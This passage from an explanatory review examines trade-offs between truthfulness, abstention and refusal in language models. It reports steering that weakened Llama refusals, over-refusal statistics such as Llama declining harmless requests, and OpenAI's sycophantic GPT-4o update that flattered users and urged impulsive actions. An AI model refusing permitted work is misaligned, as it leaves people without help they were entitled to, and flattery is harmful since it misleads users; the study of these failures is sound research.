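| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Between −2 and −3, the loss of safety grew much faster than the gain in truthfulness. At −2, the model gained 1.2 points on TruthfulQA, and unsafe replies to AdvBench rose by 1.4 points. At −3, the model gained 5.8 points, but unsafe replies rose by 27.1 points. A developer using this direction would have to accept either a tiny gain in truthfulness or a large loss of safety.

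Two published methods for making models more truthful also weakened Llama-3-8B's refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues tested one of them, a steering method, on three sizes of Llama-2 too, and the steered models gave unsafe replies to between 9 and 26 per cent of AdvBench prompts. They don't report results for these models without steering. But An and colleagues tested two of the three sizes on their own set of harmful questions, without documents, and found that the models gave unsafe replies to at most 0.5 per cent of them, so the steering probably caused most of the failures.

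### Whether the same heads control both

Mahmoud and colleagues think the trade-off arises because some attention heads carry signals for both hallucination and refusal. To find the heads involved in hallucination, they silenced one head at a time and measured how this changed the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer:

influence = fall in log P(wrong answer) − fall in log P(right answer)

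A positive result means that the head was supporting the wrong answer. They used a similar comparison between refusals and harmful replies to find the heads involved in refusal, and some heads were in both groups. Steering towards truthfulness reduced the activity of both groups. When they reduced the influence of 20 shared heads in the unsteered model, it refused far fewer harmful requests.

This shows that the shared heads matter for refusal, but it is weaker evidence that sharing causes the trade-off. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report what happens when 20 randomly chosen heads are silenced instead. They also looked for refusal heads using harmful requests on which steering had already made the model fail, which could exaggerate the overlap. Both searches used questions with two options, A and B, so some of the shared heads might just help the model choose a letter.

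Strong steering could also have damaged the model more generally. The usual check is to push the model equally hard in a random direction. If refusals then fail just as often, the loss of safety has little to do with truthfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues report no such test for steering. Some of the steered replies they print begin with garbled words such as "I'm't" and "I'm'd", which suggests at least some wider damage. However, a model that was breaking down would be unlikely to get more TruthfulQA questions right. The measurements therefore show a trade-off for this direction in this model, but it remains a hypothesis that shared heads cause it.

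### Protecting refusal during training

Mahmoud and colleagues' repair does include a random comparison. It addresses a related problem, that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the mixed activity of the heads into simpler features, to identify features linked to refusal. At each step of fine-tuning, they then removed the part of the update that would affect those features:

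permitted update = proposed update − the part that affects refusal features

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. For the random comparison, they protected randomly chosen features instead.

| Fine-tuning | Right on commonsense questions | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, with a small add-on | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
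| Random features protected | 81.9% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Refusal features protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Protecting the refusal features kept the model safe without making it worse at the task, while protecting random features had little effect. The differences in safety were small, about a dozen replies on AdvBench, but they were much larger when the training data also contained harmful examples. In that test, 55.2 per cent of AdvBench prompts led to unsafe replies after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 40.0 per cent with random features protected and 4.0 per cent with refusal features protected. The method also kept another model, Qwen2.5-7B, safer than ordinary fine-tuning did.

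Protecting refusal features did not reduce truthfulness either. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B scored 34.8 per cent before fine-tuning, 33.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 36.5 per cent after fine-tuning with refusal features protected. The loss of safety in fine-tuning therefore came largely from the method. Mahmoud and colleagues did not apply this protection to steering, so they have not shown that a model steered at −3 or −5 could make the larger gains and still refuse harmful requests.

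### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a different link between truthfulness and declining to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute model built from features that are easier to interpret. They then tested their findings by changing the same features in the original model.

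Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when prompted without the usual chat format. In theory, a base model with no information about a person should make this kind of guess. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku said it could find no definite record of him.

The difference seems to come from a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in chats. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known people and known answers suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for his name weaken the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

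The circuit can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

These examples show only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features a lot to affect the replies, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

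Their findings do not confirm that hallucination and refusal of harmful requests share components. They call the "can't answer" response a refusal, but it is abstention. They describe a separate set of features for harmful requests, which combines signals about many specific dangers, and they did not test whether it overlaps with the "can't answer" features. Both sets can lead to a reply that begins "I apologize", so they may share some later steps.

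In Haiku, weakening the tendency to decline caused a false answer, whereas in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment weaker refusals came with more truthful answers. These results could be consistent if steering simply made Llama more likely to answer. That would improve its answers about common misconceptions, where it may have learned the right answer but fail to give it, and cause false answers about people it has learned nothing about. Testing the steered model on questions about invented people would show whether it had become more truthful or only less likely to decline.

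## Comparisons across many models

Leaderboards rank many finished models on the same test. They cover far more systems than any experiment, but they rarely show why one model did better than another. Their percentages can also be misleading, because measures with similar names use different denominators.

Suppose a model receives 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its "hallucination rate" is 10 per cent if we divide the wrong answers by all 100 questions, 14 per cent if we divide by the 70 it attempted, and 25 per cent if we divide by the 40 it did not get right.

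### Two candidates for the most truthful model

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses the last of these totals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

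Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

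hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. In Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme, that is the right penalty for a model that should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy. In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. The headline results list only the top three models on each measure, so they leave out Fable's hallucination rate and Carbon's accuracy, but we can work out both.

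Fable's net score is its 68 per cent of right answers minus its wrong ones, so it must have been wrong on 22 per cent of the questions. It failed to get 32 per cent right, and 22/32 gives a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 73 per cent.) For Carbon, if c is now the share of right answers, the share of wrong ones is 0.11 × (1 − c), and therefore:

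c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

c = 0.65 / 1.11 ≈ 0.59

Carbon was right on about 59 per cent of the questions and wrong on about 5 per cent.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Either model could be called more truthful. Someone who asks 100 such questions gets about 9 more right answers from Fable than from Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, Fable scores 68 − 22k and Carbon scores 59 − 5k, which are equal when k is about 0.53. Fable is therefore better for a user who will check every answer anyway, and Carbon is better for a user if a wrong answer harms them more than about half as much as a right answer helps them.

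Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, but was not among the top three on net score. Its net score was therefore at most 46, which means it got at most about 48 per cent of the questions right.

The hallucination rate can also make a more accurate model look worse than a less accurate one. On the original questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions. Fable was wrong on the same share of the newer set, but its hallucination rate was more than twice as high. This is because the rate is calculated only over questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable had far fewer of those.

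Models have improved a great deal on this test. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, with 36 per cent of questions right and therefore about 31 per cent wrong. Carbon got many more right and far fewer wrong, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions from the set it was tested on. The 2025 models had evidently not reached a general limit on combining knowledge with caution.

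Models probably did not gain an unfair advantage on a large scale by learning the published questions in training. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of only 0.2 points. A more serious limitation is that the prompt tells models that no answer is better than a wrong one. Few people tell a chatbot this, so a model may guess more often in ordinary use than it does here.

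### Declining too often

HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by the number of questions it attempted. A model could get a perfect score by answering one question correctly and declining the rest, so HalluLens also reports false refusals, which are answerable questions that the model declined. Most of these refusals were abstentions, in which the model said that it did not know. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models on one set of factual questions but declined 56.77 per cent of the answerable ones.

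The same model did well in the first AA-Omniscience results, with a higher net score than newer models that beat it on tests of general ability, such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Jackson and colleagues put it in the group with less knowledge but few hallucinations. Its hallucination rate alone does not show how many answers it withheld. Some of those abstentions may have been honest, because HalluLens treats a question as answerable if the answer is in Wikipedia, and a model can train on an article without remembering every fact in it.

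Users dislike abstention. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people rate 18 replies each from a chatbot that never, sometimes or often declined to answer. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied when the chatbot declined, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Giving a reason for declining made them more satisfied with the chatbot that sometimes declined, but not with the one that often did. Declining some questions also didn't lead people to rate a chatbot's other answers as more accurate. A leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes is therefore likely to favour models that guess. However, the participants had no stake in the answers, and might have felt differently about a false one that cost them money.

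### How automatic judges score summaries

The best-known ranking for summaries comes from Vectara, which also sells a hallucination detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations. Vectara therefore has a commercial reason to show that summaries contain errors and that its detector can find them.

To rank a model, Vectara asks it to write a short summary of each article in a collection, using only the information in that article. A detector called HHEM, a fairly small model trained for this task, then compares each summary with its article and scores the summary between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The current collection, which is not public, has more than 7,700 texts of up to 32,000 tokens, ranging from a news story about panic attacks to a technical manual for a processor.

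Vectara calculates a model's hallucination rate only from the articles the model summarised. Suppose a model hallucinates in 10 of 100 summaries. If it had declined 5 of those 10 articles, its rate would fall to 5 in 95, or 5.3 per cent, without any improvement in its summaries. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and it limited its list of the top 25 to models that summarised at least 95 per cent. The model in this example would still meet that threshold.

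When Vectara launched this version, soon after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. The results are about a year old and do not cover today's leading models.

The accuracy of these rates depends on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors with human labels on four sets of summaries. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on this measure. Although most of the researchers worked at Vectara, they found that the open version of its detector, HHEM, averaged only 65.8 per cent when it judged whole summaries. The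 best of the larger models they tried, GPT-4o with a suitable prompt, averaged 77.4 per cent. Vectara now uses a commercial version of HHEM, but its launch post gives no accuracy figures for it.

Tamber and colleagues then built a better judge, FaithJudge. It gives a language model, o3-mini, other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors, and has it check a new summary for errors. On FaithBench, the collection of difficult summaries described earlier, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones, a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent. The best result without the marked examples was 68.8 per cent. But FaithJudge can judge only summaries of articles for which such examples exist, and its balanced accuracy fell to 77.6 per cent when the test included the borderline cases and counted them as errors.

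An imperfect judge distorts low error rates most. If FaithJudge made mistakes at these rates everywhere, a model with errors in 5 per cent of its summaries would score about 17 per cent, and one with errors in 10 per cent would score about 20 per cent. The scores would be close even though the second model's true rate is twice the first's. The real distortion is likely to be smaller, because the judge would probably raise fewer false alarms on easier articles.

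Model rankings are more reliable than the hallucination rates themselves. Three judges marked 52, 31 and 71 of the same 511 replies by Gemini 2.0 Flash as hallucinated. Two of them ranked the model ahead of o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The third, Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, ranked it just behind o3-mini, so no judge simply favoured its own replies. Tamber and colleagues also compared rankings of ten models with a ranking based on human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing leaderboard.

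### An overall score and its parts

FaithJudge's overall rate combines results for summarising, answering questions from supplied passages, and describing a business from a data record. The table gives early 2025 results for six of the models, with the two sets of summaries added together.

| Model | Overall | Summaries | Answers from passages | Business descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
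| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 14.0% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.5% | 16.7% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 19.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 25.7% | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 23.0% | 12.2% | 51.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B came last overall because it did badly on the business descriptions. On summaries alone, it did slightly better than Llama 4 Maverick, and Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 222 summaries per model, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

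Neither leaderboard measures the overall quality of a summary, and Tamber and colleagues concede that a model could score well by copying. Vectara's prompt limits a summary to 20 per cent of the original length, so a model cannot copy the whole text but can still copy a few sentences. Vectara's measures do not include a control curve like the one Ladhak and colleagues used.

### Do reasoning models summarise less faithfully?

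Vectara reported that several reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, had hallucination rates above 10 per cent on its new collection. This might suggest that reasoning makes summaries less faithful. Vectara instructs the models not to infer anything, but a model that has just worked through a text's implications may be more likely to include some of them.

Other comparisons do not show the same pattern. In the later results on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek-R1, had hallucination rates of 6.7 and 9.8 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for GPT-4o, which does not reason first. An August 2025 copy of Vectara's old leaderboard, kept by the software project index Ecosyste.ms, lists o3-mini at high effort at 0.8 per cent and Vectara's own model at 0.9 per cent. The same setting of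 o3-mini had a rate of 12.5 per cent on FaithJudge, so the choice of texts and judge can affect the rate far more than the choice between most models.

*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, reports results consistent with FaithJudge's. It tested 37 models in Chinese, including 15 reasoning models, for both factual errors and unfaithfulness to a source. GPT-5 in its thinking mode ranked first.

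These rankings cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models also differ from the others in age, size and training. They may also write longer summaries, and Vectara reports average length but does not adjust the rates for it. A fair test would give one model the same articles with reasoning switched on and off, and hold summary length constant. The GPT-4.1 experiment described earlier came close to this, but its result depended on which automatic measure the researchers used.

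### Good memory and good reading

Models that are similarly faithful to a supplied document can differ widely in how accurately they answer from memory. Google's FACTS benchmark scores these two abilities separately, as grounding and recall. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports both scores, along with scores for questions that allow a web search.

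| Model | Grounding | Recall | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were level on grounding, but more than 20 points apart on recall. Search reduced the largest recall gap, between Gemini and Claude, from 46 points to 11, as we would expect if much of the gap came from missing facts. Some of it may have come from caution, because abstaining lowers an accuracy score as much as answering wrongly. Google made both the benchmark and the model with the best overall score, Gemini, at 68.8 per cent. That score is the average of these three tests and a fourth on images, where Gemini scored 46.1 per cent, so it is a poor measure of how well the model summarises a document.

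### Refusals in 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful replies to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032, where −1 would mean a perfect trade-off and 0 no linear relationship). If the models differed only in caution, those that refused more harmless requests should have given fewer harmful replies. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, with a smaller set of harmful ones for comparison.

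| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful replies to harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures than Llama-3-8B, a model of about the same size. Llama's refusals of harmless requests were therefore not necessary for its level of safety. For example, when a user asked for help with a website for debates about free speech, Llama replied that it could not create one.

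Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, and the overall result depends heavily on it. For the other 20 models, the figures in the study's appendix give a correlation of about −0.40. That is a moderate relationship in the direction a trade-off would produce, though with so few models it could be due to chance. The study's claim that the two kinds of mistake are "effectively orthogonal" is stronger than its data allow.

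Measurement error may also have hidden part of a relationship, because random errors in either measure push a correlation towards zero. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. Their figures correlated at 0.990 for refusals of harmless requests but only 0.356 for harmful replies, mostly because the judges disagreed about replies that combined a warning with some help. One of the researchers checked 50 of the disagreements and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41. The two numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels every time, so this check is hard to rely on.

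How safe a model appeared also depended on the kind of request. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful replies to 29.71 per cent of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, but to 0.22 per cent of those in ToxiGen, a set of hateful statements about minorities.

Averages can also hide which groups the mistakes affect most. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 per cent of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, but 16.32 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Airavata gave harmful replies to 4.22 per cent of the harmful prompts overall, but to 8.99 per cent of those about people with mental disabilities.

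### How a trade-off can vanish from a table

Even a correlation of zero across models is compatible with a trade-off within each model. Suppose two chatbots use a good detector of harmful requests and two use a poor one, and in each pair one developer has chosen a lenient threshold and the other a strict one.

| Chatbot | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
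| Good detector, lenient | 2% | 4% |
| Good detector, strict | 4% | 2% |
| Poor detector, lenient | 6% | 20% |
| Poor detector, strict | 20% | 6% |

Each developer faces the threshold trade-off described earlier, yet the correlation between the two kinds of mistake across the four chatbots is exactly zero. Differences between detectors make both kinds rise together, differences between thresholds make one rise as the other falls, and in this example the two effects cancel out. The correlation would be positive if the detectors varied more and negative if the thresholds varied more, although no chatbot's own trade-off curve would have changed.

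The same reasoning applies to false answers and abstention. Fable and Carbon may have different thresholds, different knowledge or both, and one pair of scores per model isn't enough to tell which. Al Hasan and Biswas also tested each model at a single setting. To find a model's own trade-off curve, they would have had to vary its caution while keeping everything else the same.

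## What deployed systems have shown

When a company changes a chatbot or summariser that millions of people use, some of the side effects become public. A few of these cases are well documented, but most accounts of the causes come from the companies themselves, which have data that outsiders lack and an interest in how they are portrayed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

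OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals that score, for example, correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. The honest reply scores higher overall as long as user ratings make up less than 40 per cent of the reward. If three changes each shift 15 per cent of the total weight towards what users like, the flattering reply comes out ahead only when all three are combined. A developer who tested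 the changes one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong.

OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually. But it called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a test in which it removed one change at a time.

The company's checks before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked hallucination and deception, but mainly to follow progress.
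- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style.
- A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had probably made the model more sycophantic. If people like flattery, as the experiments on agreeable advice suggest, a flattering model will do well both in training and in this kind of trial. OpenAI had to choose between trusting the users' ratings and acting on the testers' unease, and it later called its decision to go ahead "the wrong call".

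OpenAI began the repair late on the Sunday by changing the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model. This removed the whole update, so users presumably also lost any real improvements in it. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings were good.

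### Complaints about a colder GPT-5

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. It also gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT's menu, and some asked for the old model back. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests.

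This looks like a fix that reduced sycophancy but also made the model less warm. However, GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the colder manner may have had another cause. We also can't tell from the complaints how many users preferred the new style, since people who are happy with a change have little reason to write about it. If OpenAI's tests were right, it could restore some warmth without restoring the sycophancy, so at least part of the loss of warmth was avoidable. But OpenAI did not say how much warmer the model had become.

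OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep ChatGPT friendly. The Decoder describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to point users more directly to mental health services and to make clear that a chatbot can't replace human relationships. The Decoder saw this as a shift away from the earlier aim of making ChatGPT more human-like.

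### Safeguards in long conversations

In the same August statement, OpenAI said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules.

Some failures of this kind would occur even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply had a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, about 0.5 per cent of conversations with five replies would contain an unsafe one, compared with about 18 per cent of those with 200 replies. More worryingly, OpenAI said that parts of the safety training may degrade, which would make later replies riskier than earlier ones. It did not explain why. One possible reason is that the text of a long and intimate exchange outweighs what the model learned from short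 training examples.

OpenAI announced several fixes, including a plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The Decoder reported that after a later update to GPT-5, the share of suicide-related replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77 to 91 per cent, and that OpenAI said the model was over 95 per cent reliable in long, difficult conversations.

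OpenAI made a further repair in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they bear on a serious risk. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier messages in the same conversation. In simulated long conversations, safe replies improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. In tests across separate conversations, they improved by 39 and 52 per cent respectively.

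These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent. It cannot mean a rise from the 95 per cent OpenAI claimed earlier, so the new tests must have been harder or measured something different.

OpenAI also checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the safety summaries. We would expect the worst side effects when someone makes a harmless request after a worrying conversation. For example, someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts last week might now ask how much of a common painkiller to take for a headache, and the safety summary could make the chatbot refuse. OpenAI reported no separate test of harmless requests like this one.

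The notes can also be wrong. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. An error in a summary could therefore prompt a needless refusal or hide a real danger in a conversation.

### Apple's news alerts

Apple offered iPhone users short AI summaries of their notifications, including news alerts. In December 2024, some readers received a summary of BBC alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The summary appeared next to the BBC's logo. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported.

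Apple promised improvements, but the statement it gave the BBC did not explain the errors. Extreme shortening probably contributed to them. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*, the feature tries to fit several notifications from one app into a single sentence. That leaves only a few words for each story. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* describes a summary that combined at least three Washington Post stories and began with the false claim that Pete Hegseth, then Donald Trump's nominee for defence secretary, had been fired.

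A summariser can safely drop few words from a headline. The programmer Simon Willison cites a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, which Apple's notification summary feature shortened to "Netanyahu arrested". Without the word "warrant", the summary reported an arrest that had not happened. Research summaries that omit the limits of a finding have a similar fault, but they usually have room for a qualification, while a phone alert may not.

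The model may also have been too weak for the task. Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from a model with 3 billion parameters running on the phone, which is small by current standards. A larger model might have kept "warrant" within the same length. Nobody outside Apple has separated the effects of model size and the length limit.

Suspending the feature prevented further false summaries of news, but it also removed the accurate ones. On 22 July 2025 Apple brought the feature back in a test version of its next operating system. Users now had to choose whether to include news apps, and they saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also mentions a way to report faulty summaries. Apple said the summaries had improved, but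 the warning doesn't make them more accurate. A reader who follows it has to open each story, so the summary saves little of the time it was meant to save.

### News questions in 14 languages

We can't calculate an error rate from Apple's false alerts alone, because that requires a sample chosen without knowing which answers were wrong. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected such a sample of chatbot answers.

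For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They worked in 14 languages and asked each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent and at least a minor one in 81 per cent.

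Significant problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers. These included missing sources and claims that the cited page did not support, which are failures of faithfulness. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20 per cent of answers, and 14 per cent lacked important context.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
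| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing was much worse than that of the other three, which raised the overall figure considerably. Without Gemini, the average was about 34 per cent. All four were almost level on accuracy, at 18 to 22 per cent.

Outdated information was one of the most common faults. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot's answer to a Dutch broadcaster named him as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Its answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, which matched its source, a 2006 article, but was almost 20 years out of date.

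Deployed systems sometimes reworded direct quotations. A union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions". This would be a fair paraphrase in an ordinary summary, but readers take quotation marks to mean that she used those exact words. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with them.

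Results also varied widely by question. Leaving sources aside, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of questions, and may also depend on the request to use particular broadcasters, which most users would not make. The broadcasters who judged the answers also have a stake in the results, because they compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how chatbots use their work.

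The BBC had run a smaller version of the study about six months earlier. Among the chatbot answers it assessed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in the first round to 37 per cent in the second. The comparison is imperfect because the first round used paid versions of some chatbots and the second used free ones, but that difference would be more likely to hide an improvement than to create one.

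### Tests of news answers in 2026

The EBU was still quoting the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 per cent of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent the year before.

A Polish research company repeated the study on a smaller scale, asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 60 questions each. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports significant errors in 46 per cent of answers and serious inaccuracies in 19 per cent, almost the same as in the larger study. The figures for sourcing, 27 per cent in the Polish study and 31 per cent in the larger one, are harder to compare because the two studies seem to have treated missing sources differently. Gemini gave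 no sources in the Polish test, and the 27 per cent appears to be the average for ChatGPT and Perplexity only, whereas the EBU and BBC counted missing sources as a problem.

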